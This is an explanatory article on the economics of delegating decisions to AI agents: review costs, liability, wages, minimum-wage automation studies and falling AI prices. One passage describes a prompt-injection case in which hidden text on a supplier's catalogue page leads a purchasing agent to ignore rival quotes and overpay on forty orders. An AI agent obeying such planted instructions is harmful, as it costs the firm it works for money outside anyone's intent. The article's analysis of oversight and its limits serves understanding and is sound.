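# How Wages, Labour Law and Liability Affect the Delegation of Decisions to AI Agents

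## What it means to delegate decisions to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and takes actions along the way, such as looking up a record, sending a message or making a payment. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. A company that uses an agent has to decide how much the agent may do without a person's approval. The answer depends partly on how capable and reliable the agent is. It also depends on the wages of the people who would otherwise do or check the work, the cost of running the agent, what the law requires when staff lose their jobs or software makes decisions about customers, and who pays when something goes wrong.

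### One refund, handled four ways

Take an online clothes shop. A customer writes that an $80 coat arrived torn and asks for the money back.

In the oldest arrangement, a clerk reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, decides whether to pay, and issues any payment. The work goes faster when an AI model advises the clerk. The model summarises the complaint, finds the relevant line of the policy and recommends paying, but the clerk still makes the decision and sends the money.

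An agent can also do the whole job up to the last step. It reads the complaint, finds the order, decides on a full refund, prepares the payment and drafts a reply, then waits for a clerk to approve or reject the result. Alternatively, the shop can let the agent pay the $80 and send the reply without approval. A person then sees the case only afterwards, if at all, in a log or when the customer complains.

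Delegation means letting an agent choose and act, and it increases as a person checks fewer of the agent's actions beforehand. The shop might let its agent pay any claim up to $100 and send larger ones to a clerk. If nine claims in ten fall within the limit, nine-tenths of the agent's refunds take effect without a person checking them. This fraction is the unreviewed share, written *a*. It is 0 when the agent only gives advice or a clerk checks every refund, and 1 when the agent acts alone. But a clerk who approves 400 refunds an hour is not reading them, so the shop's true *a* is then close to 1, whatever its procedures state.

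### What the shop pays, and what others pay

Economists call the price of an input to production a factor price. The two that matter most here are the clerk's wage and the cost of running the AI. The shop pays the wage both for doing the work and for checking it. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to check a refund costs the shop $1 per check. This is the review cost, *c*, which the shop saves each time it lets a refund through unchecked.

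If the shop wants fewer clerks, it has to comply with employment protection, meaning legal limits on dismissal such as notice periods, severance pay, duties to consult staff and restrictions on the grounds for termination. These limits make it more expensive to replace a current clerk but do much less to stop the shop from leaving a vacancy unfilled. Other rules apply to the agent itself. For example, the shop may be legally required to keep records of the agent's decisions or have a person review certain cases. The money the shop spends on meeting legal rules is its compliance cost.

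Suppose the agent also gets one unreviewed refund in 200 wrong, and the average mistake does $60 of damage. The expected harm of an unreviewed refund, *h*, is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the damage, or 30 cents. Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, may fall on the shop, which is the deployer (the firm that puts the agent to work), or on the developer that built the agent, and sometimes in practice on nobody. The borne share, *s*, is the fraction of the harm that the deployer itself pays for. When the agent pays a fraudster, the shop loses its own money and *s* is 1. When the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer who gives up after one email, the customer bears the loss and the shop may even be $80 better off. The customer's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the firm whose decision caused it.

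Checking is also limited in ways that more money cannot fix immediately. Three clerks who each take two minutes to check a refund can check 90 an hour. If the agent handles 500 an hour, the shop must find more checkers, slow the agent down or leave most refunds unchecked. Oversight capacity is the amount of agent activity that the available people and tools can check well enough to catch serious errors. It depends on skill and attention as much as on headcount.

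### Why figures on AI use do not measure delegation

A shop can give every clerk an AI assistant without delegating any decisions, or it can delegate many decisions to a single agent with access to the payments system. Most official statistics put both kinds of shop in the same category, as users of AI.

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) and statistics agency ran one of the larger recent surveys, the *Survey of Business Operations 2026* (MBIE, 2026). They invited 19,985 of the country's 46,480 firms with six or more employees, and 9,904 completed it between 8 June and 26 July 2026. This response rate of about half is modest for a survey that firms were legally required to answer. Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the firms surveyed were using AI and another 18% planned to. Strydom's *AI Has Not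 Changed How Many People Businesses Employ* (2026), a commentary for the law firm Lex Praxis, gives more of the results. Among firms using AI, 88% reported no effect on their overall employment, 58% reported higher worker productivity, 46% said AI had automated tasks their workers used to do, and 24% said it had created new tasks.

All of this concerns AI in general, and the 88% supports only limited conclusions. It counts firms rather than workers, covers twelve months, and rests on managers' own reports. It is also a poor measure of who makes decisions. Strydom describes an employee who used to write a report and now checks what the tool wrote. In the clothes shop, this would be a clerk who used to issue refunds and now approves them. Headcount stays the same, and it need not change even when the clerk later stops checking small refunds and leaves them to the AI.

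MBIE's questions on AI did not cover who approves what a system does, so even the 46% does not measure delegation. MBIE defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots, online recommendation algorithms and self-driving vehicles. It asked managers whose firms used AI whether it had automated workers' tasks, and if so how repetitive, complex or dangerous those tasks were. A firm that uses AI to set prices would give the same answer whether a manager approved each price or never saw the prices.

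Singapore's AI adoption rate depends heavily on what counts as adoption. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports on a Ministry of Manpower survey of 2,560 private-sector establishments with 486,600 workers, conducted from January to March 2026. The headline adoption rate of 28.5% includes the 7.4% of firms that were only planning to use AI. Without them, the rate is 21.1%. Employees were actively using AI in 11.3% of firms, while 6.0% were piloting it and 3.8% had integrated it into their processes. Adoption also varies with firm size, from 23.9% of firms with fewer than 25 employees to 76.4% of those with more than 500. New Zealand's ministry excluded the smallest firms, which may explain some of the difference between the two countries' adoption rates.

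The two surveys had roughly similar results on jobs. Among Singaporean firms piloting or using AI, 6.2% had reduced headcount and 8.5% reported lower hiring, while 18.9% had redesigned jobs.

Integrating AI into processes is closer to delegation than having employees use it, and 3.8% is a small number. Even an integrated system may wait for a person's approval at every step. Soon also found that 37.5% of firms with more than 500 employees had started or planned AI governance policies, against 13.5% of those with fewer than 200. Such a policy might specify which of an agent's actions need approval, or only forbid staff to paste customer data into a chatbot, and the figures do not distinguish between the two.

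A survey by Datacom, an IT services company, does count agents separately. It found that 68% of New Zealand organisations use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 13% use agentic or autonomous systems, according to management.co.nz's *AI uptake rises but leadership gap a barrier to AI at scale*. A vendor's survey is weaker evidence than an official one, and the 13% figure doesn't show how much those agents may do unchecked. But the fivefold difference is large enough to suggest that the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to the share delegating anything to it.

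### Rating how much people leave to the agent

AI developers are well placed to observe what people actually delegate, because the conversations pass through their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a measure of delegation in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A model rates Claude's autonomy in each anonymised conversation, meaning how far the user leaves decisions to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average in the November 2025 sample was about 3.5.

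Autonomy in this sense differs from automation. Someone who asks an AI to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task, so Anthropic counts the request as highly automated. But its autonomy is low, because translation leaves little to decide. By the same reasoning, an agent told to pay every claim under $100 with a valid receipt would score low on autonomy, while one told to keep customers happy within reason would score high.

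The ratings are rough. Anthropic compared its new classifiers with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of transcripts, and claims only that the ratings are right about direction. A higher average means people left more to Claude, but a difference of half a point is not an exact measurement.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used the scale, with its ends now labelled "none" and "extreme", to compare ways of working with Claude. Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, an agent built for programming, than in a combined group of ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks.

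About a third of that difference arises because people use Claude Code for things like building apps, which involves more choices than translating a letter. The other two-thirds came from people leaving more to Claude on the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so took a single prompt. For scripts and snippets of code, the gap in autonomy was 0.53 points. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared.

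Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more to this gap than the underlying model. Opus, the more capable of the models compared, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that all ran on Sonnet, a smaller model. The conclusion is plausible, but people choose their product, and somebody who uses a programming tool to write a blog post is unusual and quite possibly likes to delegate. The comparison also groups Cowork with chat, even though Cowork sessions can run for hours without the user, so the gap between an agent and plain chat may well be wider than 0.37.

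Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) takes a different approach and counts decisions. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and about 16 in sessions where it also made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

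The clothes shop would look much the same if a manager wrote the refund policy and an agent applied it to each customer. Leaving the planning to a manager gives some protection, but less than it sounds, because a sensible policy doesn't help a customer whose order the agent has misread.

Both measures record who made the choices, not the share of outcomes that went unreviewed. A person may still check an outcome before it takes effect. For example, an AI may write a blog post from one prompt, but the person who publishes it may read every line first. How often users automatically approve an agent's actions is a separate quantity, which Anthropic has tracked in other work.

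Relying on one company's users also limits the findings. People in computing and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of US employment but roughly 30% of Claude's use, so the averages lean towards work in which a failed test often exposes a mistake. Anthropic cannot see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone ran the code. Its count of decisions also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which most resemble an agent paying refunds alone and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. For firms that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic could analyse only single exchanges, with no record of what came before or after.

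Above all, it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript why a firm delegated. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more computing, but the conversations don't record the employer's wage bill, the cost of dismissing someone or who would pay for an error.

### Why evidence about robots comes in, and where it is weak

To test whether higher labour costs or stricter dismissal law changes what firms delegate to machines, researchers need several years of data on many firms, and a change in wages or law that affected only some of them. AI agents have not been in use long enough to provide this, so much of the causal evidence comes from industrial robots and older software.

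The comparison with robots works best for the choice between paying a person and paying for a machine, but it is weak on discretion. A welding robot repeats a motion that engineers settled in advance, and nobody approves each weld because there is hardly anything to decide. An agent handling refunds has to interpret a customer's complaint, and the shop has to keep deciding how many of the agent's choices to check. Evidence on robots can therefore show whether firms replace workers when wages rise, but very little about how closely they supervise the replacement. The timing may also differ, because a firm typically buys a robot and uses it for years, whereas it can rent an agent by the task and widen its permissions in an afternoon.

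## The cost comparison behind a decision to delegate

A firm decides whether to use an AI agent, and then how much of the agent's work a person will check before it takes effect. Wages affect both choices, because the firm saves the wages of the people the agent replaces but still pays the people who check its work. Economists have studied the first choice closely, mostly for industrial robots and software, but have studied the second much less.

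### Choosing between a worker and an agent

The first choice comes from the task-based theory of automation, which treats production as a set of tasks that a firm can assign to people or machines. In an influential version, *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), the firm compares the cost per unit of work for each task that machines can do, and picks the cheaper option. For a worker, that cost is the wage divided by the worker's productivity at the task. Higher wages therefore move tasks to machines only if machines can already do them and firms had been using people because they cost less.

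In this theory, automation does not have to reduce overall employment, because firms also create new tasks in which people have the advantage. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) used industry data to separate these effects for machines that predate AI agents. It attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

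Automation can save a firm money and still waste the economy's resources. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour but could earn only $24 elsewhere. Economists call the $6 difference a rent. Replacing the clerk with a machine that costs $27 an hour saves the firm $3 an hour, but it uses $27 of resources to free labour worth $24. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) shows that automation targets tasks with high rents, and that the automation driven by rents is inefficient.

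For an agent, the comparison also has to include review and mistakes. The firm gains from using one if

agent's running cost + review + harm the firm pays for < worker's pay + worker's errors.

In the clothes shop example, with made-up figures, a clerk on $30 an hour who spends five minutes on a refund costs $2.50, and the clerk's mistakes add 20 cents, for a total of $2.70. If the agent costs 20 cents per refund to run and a clerk spends two minutes checking each one, the total is $1.20. The agent is worth using even if the shop checks every refund, because checking a refund is much quicker than processing it.

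In professional work, checking takes up more of the saving. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own jobs. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's attempt. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert reviewed the output and redid whatever failed. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a better one would leave less to redo, but an expert would still have to review its output. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times even if every output were right.

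GDPval measured AI models producing documents to a full specification, not agents taking actions, and real assignments are often vaguer. Still, it shows how strongly firms can be tempted to skip review. Checking everything limits the speed-up to less than four times, and a firm can get closer to the higher figure in the announcement by checking nothing.

### How much of the agent's work to check

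Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for the second choice. The expected cost per action, leaving out the agent's running cost, is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *a* is the unreviewed share, *c* is the review cost and *h* is the expected harm of an unreviewed action. The first term is what the firm spends on checking. The second is the harm from unchecked actions, which grows faster than *a* because an unnoticed mistake can feed into later actions. The number *β* sets how much faster.

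Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent at a manufacturer. A supplier's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the same page would have placed one bad order. When *β* is 1.5, the value they use for their illustrations, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 2.5 times as high when no actions are reviewed as when nearly all are.

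If mistakes did not spread, *β* would be zero, and the firm would check every action if *h* were above *c* and none if *h* were below it. When mistakes do spread, the cheapest policy can be to check only some actions. In the clothes shop, a check costs $1 and the expected harm is 30 cents, so *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.3. Checking every refund costs $1 per refund, checking none costs 75 cents, and the cheapest policy, leaving 78% unchecked, costs 73 cents. Each additional unchecked refund saves $1 and adds less than $1 of harm until the shop reaches 78%, after which it adds more.

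Darapaneni and colleagues count all of the harm, whoever suffers it. A firm deciding for itself counts only the part it pays for, so *sh* takes the place of *h*, where *s* is the borne share. The unreviewed share that costs the firm least is then

*a*\* = (*c* − *sh*) / (2*βsh*),

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. With *β* at 1.5, the firm checks everything when its expected bill for an unreviewed action is at least as large as the review cost. It checks nothing when that bill is a quarter of the review cost or less. At GDPval's $86 per review, a firm would stop checking once it expected to pay less than about $21.50 for an unreviewed piece of work.

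Darapaneni and colleagues call their equation a conceptual model and say that nobody has estimated its parameters, so these numbers are not forecasts. The results are also sensitive to *β*. For the same shop, *a*\* is 1 if *β* is 0.5 and 0.39 if *β* is 3. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. More expensive review raises *a*\*, and a larger bill for harm lowers it.

The formula also treats all actions as equally risky, whereas a sensible firm checks the riskiest first. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) sets out a related calculation in which the firm decides for each kind of situation whether the agent may proceed alone. It weighs the extra cost of having a person handle a decision against a penalty for errors if too much is left to the agent. On this approach, a firm has reason to review only some actions even if mistakes never spread. Suppose one refund in 200 is wrong,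 whatever its size, and a check costs $1. Checking then saves money only where a mistake would cost the shop more than $200. If the check costs $1.20, the threshold rises to $240, and refunds where a mistake would cost between $200 and $240 go out unchecked.

Much of an agent's work takes several steps, so the firm also has to decide where in the sequence to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds human checking to the task-based theory. In its model, the AI can carry out a run of steps while a worker checks only the final result. If that result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole run. Each check takes the worker the same time whether the run has one step or three, so longer runs save human work as long as they don't fail too often.

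Delegating several steps together can give the AI a step that a person does better. In one example, the middle step of three takes a worker 6 units of time. The AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time, so using the AI for that step and checking each attempt would take 11.7 units on average. If each step were assigned separately, the worker would do the first two and the AI the last, for a total of 35.4 units. Giving the AI all three and checking only at the end takes 15.6 units, even though about three in four attempts fail. This is faster because the worker avoids the first step, which takes 25 units by hand, and each check at the end takes only 4.

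Demirer and colleagues also looked for this pattern in data on how people use Claude. AI-executed steps tended to cluster, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI when the neighbouring steps did. This evidence concerns AI use in general and cannot show whether anyone checked the steps along the way. The model also assumes that the final check catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. These assumptions are reasonable for a draft report, but much less so for an agent that emails a customer or pays a supplier halfway through, because rejecting the final result won't undo either action.

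### When other people pay for part of the harm

A riskier kind of refund might still have *c* at $1 but *h* at 50 cents. If the shop pays for all the harm, it leaves a third of these refunds unchecked, at a total cost of 92 cents each.

If customers bear half of the harm, the shop's formula contains 25 cents instead of 50, and *a*\* rises from 0.33 to 1. The shop stops checking refunds altogether and pays about 63 cents per refund. Customers lose the same amount, so the total cost is $1.25 per refund, whereas checking each one would have cost $1.

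Compared with leaving a third of refunds unchecked, dropping all review saves the shop 17 cents per refund but costs customers an extra 50 cents.

Review cost and the harm the firm bears affect the unreviewed share, *a*\*, only through their ratio. A 20% rise in reviewers' pay therefore has the same effect on *a*\* as a fall in the firm's share of the harm from 100% to 83%. Rising pay can weaken supervision even where the law makes the firm pay for every mistake, though the firm then bears the cost of reviewing less.

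### Why higher pay affects both choices

More expensive labour makes agents more attractive, but it also raises the cost of checking them, so firms that use agents have reason to check less. In the original clothes shop, with *h* at 30 cents and the shop bearing all the harm, a 20% rise in clerks' pay raises the cost of a check to $1.20 and *a*\* from 0.78 to 1. The shop then drops its remaining checks, which saves 27 cents per refund and adds 24 cents of expected harm, for a net saving of about 2 cents.

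The effect of higher wages on delegation depends on whose pay rises. A minimum wage may raise pay only for the workers an agent would replace, because the people who would check the agent's work usually earn more. A general shortage of skilled staff raises pay for both groups.

To illustrate the difference with hypothetical figures, suppose junior staff on $15 an hour spend five minutes processing each of the riskier refunds, and their errors cost 20 cents per refund. Senior staff on $30 an hour would check the agent. The agent costs 60 cents per refund to run, *h* is 50 cents, *β* is 1.5 and the shop pays for all the harm.

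| Change in pay | Cost with junior staff | Cost with the agent | Cheaper choice | Unreviewed share if the agent is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.45 | $1.52 | Junior staff | 0.33 |
| Junior pay rises 20% | $1.70 | $1.52 | Agent | 0.33 |
| All pay rises 20% | $1.70 | $1.64 | Agent | 0.47 |
| Senior pay rises 20% | $1.45 | $1.64 | Junior staff | 0.47 |

If a minimum wage raises only junior pay, the shop adopts the agent but doesn't change its checking policy. If all pay rises, the shop still adopts the agent, though by a narrower margin, and leaves nearly half of the refunds unchecked. If only reviewers become more expensive, a shop without the agent has less reason to adopt it, while a shop that already has one, and for which going back is expensive, has more reason to let it run unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls it "verification cost disease" when experts' pay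 rises faster than their efficiency at checking.

Higher pay doesn't always favour agents. In the short-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, the same worker either does the task or checks the AI's work, and using the AI costs nothing extra. The firm therefore compares the time that worker would spend on each. Doubling the wage doubles the cost of both options, so the firm's choice stays the same. Wages affect the comparison only when some costs do not rise with them, such as the price of the agent or the money lost to mistakes.

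A fall in the agent's running cost makes the firm more likely to choose the agent in the first comparison, but that cost does not appear in the formula for *a*\*, because the firm pays it whether or not anyone checks the work. For the same reason, a flat tax on each action would affect whether firms use agents but not what share of the work they review. Cheaper agents may still lead to less supervision if the firm gives them more work than its reviewers can handle.

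### When reviewers miss mistakes

The comparison so far assumes that a check catches every error. Suppose instead that reviewers catch only a fraction *r* of the errors in the work they check, and that an error they miss spreads as far as one in unchecked work. The firm still pays the full price of each check, so if reviewers catch half of the errors, each error caught costs twice as much as it would with a perfect reviewer.

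When the shop bears all the harm from the riskier refunds, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors raises the best share to leave unreviewed only slightly, from 0.33 to about 0.38. But counting the errors that reviewers miss, about half of all refunds go out without an effective check. If reviewers catch only 50% of errors, checking costs more than it saves, so the shop stops reviewing these refunds. Poor review can therefore cause harm both by letting errors through and by giving the firm a reason to stop reviewing.

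Even defining *r* is difficult for agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that people who labelled 125 agent actions for risk agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If reviewers disagree about which actions are dangerous, there is no settled list of errors to measure their performance against. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone will not reliably catch agents' mistakes, and that people need to supervise agents as the agents work.

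A firm can also shorten each check without changing the number of checks. Lijo models a reviewer who chooses how long to search a draft for a defect. In his example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and fixing one that gets through takes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a defect.

Above that threshold, a better AI saves time without making the final work more accurate. The best policy is to spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10% of drafts are defective, and about 4 minutes if 2% are. Either way, 0.85% of the finished work is still defective, because the reviewer stops when further checking would cost more than it is expected to save. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly checking finds defects, and it holds only approximately under some other assumptions.

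The reviewer's pay also affects how many defects get through. At $30 an hour, the 600 minutes are worth $300. If the reviewer's pay rises by 20% while the damage stays at $300, the firm shortens each check, and the share of finished work with a defect rises from 0.85% to about 1.02%. The firm still checks every draft, so the share it counts as unreviewed doesn't change.

Lijo also shows why time saved on review can be a misleading measure. A reviewer who believes the AI makes a tenth of its actual errors would save about 12 minutes per task, but cause a net loss of about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra defects. He tested part of this with AI models as the reviewers, so the results are little direct evidence about people. When he told the reviewing model that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let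 a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true error rate.

A firm can only find out the error rate by checking. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, it would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. A firm that stops reviewing without a similar audit is guessing at *h*.

### When the worker delegates and the firm bears the cost

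The formula for *a*\* treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, an employee often decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check its output, but bears only some of the consequences. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the resulting conflict of interest. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs the chance of success against personal effort. The institution usually has more at stake in the outcome and takes only part of the worker's effort into account.

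With the values Huang and colleagues use for their charts, delegating can benefit a worker while harming the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. For a worker who finds the task laborious, the effort of doing it is equivalent to losing 2.5 units. If that worker is also bad at spotting the AI's errors and delegates without checking, the worker saves those 2.5 units but loses 1.4 through the lower chance of success, a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 units through the lower chance of success and gains only 0.75 from the saved effort, which it counts at 30% of the worker's figure, so it ends up 1.85 units worse off.

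The worker in this example is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues call this behaviour rational over-delegation, and better AI can make it more common. Consider a second worker, equally bad at spotting errors, for whom the task takes only 1 unit of effort. With an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for the worker, but the AI is still less reliable than the worker, so the work gets worse and the institution loses a full unit.

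In the model, a small difference in how well a worker can check, or in how much effort the task takes, can also move them from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. This abrupt switch comes partly from the assumption that costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amount delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch is smoother, but over-delegation remains.

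Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched the diagnosis in 36.8%. This looks like the trade-off in the model, but the clinician read only 38 cases, so the fall in accuracy amounts to two cases. The AI was also giving advice rather than acting. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way of fitting data to the model, not as a test of it.

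Because of the same conflict, a clerk who gains nothing from catching errors has a reason to approve an agent's refunds without reading them. Huang and colleagues find that when a firm can observe checking and pays workers for it, more of them check, and AI lowers quality in a narrower range of cases. The effects of a bonus for good outcomes are less consistent, because workers differ in how well they can spot the AI's mistakes. Paying for checking also makes review more expensive, which gives the firm a reason to require fewer checks.

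## Wages and the price of AI

If firms choose between workers and machines by comparing their costs, they will give more work to machines when labour becomes relatively more expensive. Economists have tested this prediction on robots and office software, usually by looking at what firms did after the minimum wage rose. The evidence on AI is newer and weaker, and most of it concerns what happens when AI becomes cheaper or more capable, not when wages rise.

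### Minimum wages and factory robots

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest of these tests. It uses US Census Bureau records from 1992 to 2021, linked to data on imports of industrial robots. The sample covered about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A firm counted as an adopter once it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

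A 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. For example, if 100 firms in every 10,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would after the rise.

States choose their own minimum wages, and a state with a booming economy may be readier to raise its minimum. Its factories might have bought robots anyway, so simply comparing high-wage states with low-wage ones would not settle the question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore prefer to compare similar firms in counties on either side of a state border. These firms have much the same workers, suppliers and customers but face different minimum wages. According to Lichtenberg, this comparison gave an increase of 8.4%, close to the figure from the state-level analysis. The result also held after the researchers allowed for firms' size, age and industry, and for right-to-work laws,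 which restrict compulsory union fees.

The border comparison has its own weaknesses. Workers can commute, so a factory on the cheaper side may have to raise pay to keep them. Both factories then face higher wages, and the comparison understates the effect. Other forces could make it overstate the effect. Labour-intensive businesses may choose to open on the cheaper side, which would leave a higher proportion of robot users on the expensive side even if no firm had replaced a worker. A higher minimum wage may also close the least productive factories, and the survivors may be the most likely to buy robots. A state that raises its minimum wage may also change its taxes or other labour laws in the same year.

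The study identifies robots through imports, so it misses any factory that bought its machines from an American dealer. This need not distort the comparison if such purchases are equally common on both sides of the border. Econlife (2026), an economics blog, reports the researchers' concern that their average over a long period may understate the recent effect, because adoption accelerated towards the end. The study also did not follow what happened to the workers.

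Lichtenberg cites similar findings from other countries. After Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. In Turkey, a sudden 33.5% increase in the minimum wage in 2016 led medium-sized and large firms to use more robots, although the effect across firms of all sizes was not statistically significant. Both results fit the theory that a higher wage leads to automation only where a machine can do the job and the firm can afford to install it.

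### Office software and scarce farm workers

The minimum wage matters more in hotels, restaurants and shops than in factories. Dai and Qiu (2024), in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, calculate that these businesses employed about half of all US minimum-wage workers in 2018. They studied what the businesses spent on information technology after 13 state minimum-wage increases of at least 25 cents an hour. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they compared neighbouring counties across state borders, choosing neighbours where the minimum wage stayed the same for an eight-year window.

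Annual IT budgets rose by 0.512% of a site's earlier revenue, an increase of 22.4% on the previous average. This was $10,328 to $66,808 more per site per year over the first three years, depending on the method. Budgets on the two sides of the border had moved in parallel before the wage increases, which makes it less likely that budgets at the affected businesses were already following a different trend. Dai and Qiu found no significant spillovers across the border or between sites of the same company.

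IT budgets grew more in industries with more low-wage or routine jobs, as expected if firms were replacing workers. Employment was 2.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the fall was largest in the industries with the most routine jobs. But an IT budget is a loose measure of automation. It covers hardware, software, services and communications, and the extra spending added about two personal computers per site, which does not show that machines took over any decisions.

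Research on total investment is less consistent. Dai and Qiu cite two US studies in which firms invested less after minimum wage increases, and another in which manufacturers spent more on machinery. Either result is possible in theory, because more expensive staff give a business a reason to replace them but also a reason to shrink, and a smaller business needs less equipment. Patent counts in research published by the Cato Institute help to separate these two effects. Applications for automation patents had not changed before minimum wage increases but rose afterwards, while applications for other patents did not rise. Higher wages may therefore affect which machines inventors develop as well as which ones firms buy.

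Labour can also become scarce without a change in the minimum wage. The Bracero programme brought Mexican workers to US farms on temporary contracts until the end of 1964. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), as summarised by Dai and Qiu, found that employers responded to the exclusion of these workers by adopting new production technologies where they could. A farmer who loses pickers can mechanise only if a machine exists that can pick the crop. AI agents may be more flexible, since the same model can attempt many kinds of office work.

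This evidence supports the prediction that expensive labour leads firms to automate, but it concerns earlier machines and mostly low-paid work. Much of the work that firms give to AI agents, such as programming, is well paid.

### The falling price of AI

The minimum wage increases in these studies were small compared with the fall in the price of AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell roughly a thousandfold in two years.

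Average prices changed little during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens read and between $2 and $4 per million written, because customers moved to better models as they came out. Open-source models, which any hosting company can run, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet they accounted for less than 30% of tokens for most of the period. These are list prices, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) notes that data collected from a website cannot show what customers paid.

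The newest models have also become more expensive. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5. Price trends therefore differ greatly between firms that need the best model available and firms that need an agent only for work a 2023 model could do.

Agents also use more tokens. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenRouter's own records. Between June and October 2026, the average request for agent work used 48,282 tokens, compared with 9,477 for requests that involved neither agent work nor coding. At $1 per million tokens, the agent's request would cost about 5 cents, which a clerk on $30 an hour earns in six seconds. A job may take many requests, and tokens the model writes cost more, but for simple work the running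 cost can be very small.

Token use has grown sharply as prices have fallen. Borri and colleagues counted tokens from responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or query a database. These made up 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later, while the total grew more than twentyfold. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

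Once an agent is cheap to run, wages can matter more to the decision to delegate than further price cuts. In the original clothes shop example, the agent costs 20 cents per refund, so making it free would save the shop only another 20 cents. If clerks' pay rises by 10%, processing a refund by hand costs 25 cents more and checking the agent's work costs 10 cents more. The agent's cost advantage therefore grows by 15 cents per refund, three-quarters of what the shop would save if the agent were free.

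### How customers respond to the price of AI

Demirer and colleagues also estimated a price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when the price rises by 1%. Their preferred estimate, −1.11, comes from comparing companies that host the same open-source model at different prices. When a host cuts its price by 1%, customers buy about 1.1% more tokens from it, so its revenue barely changes.

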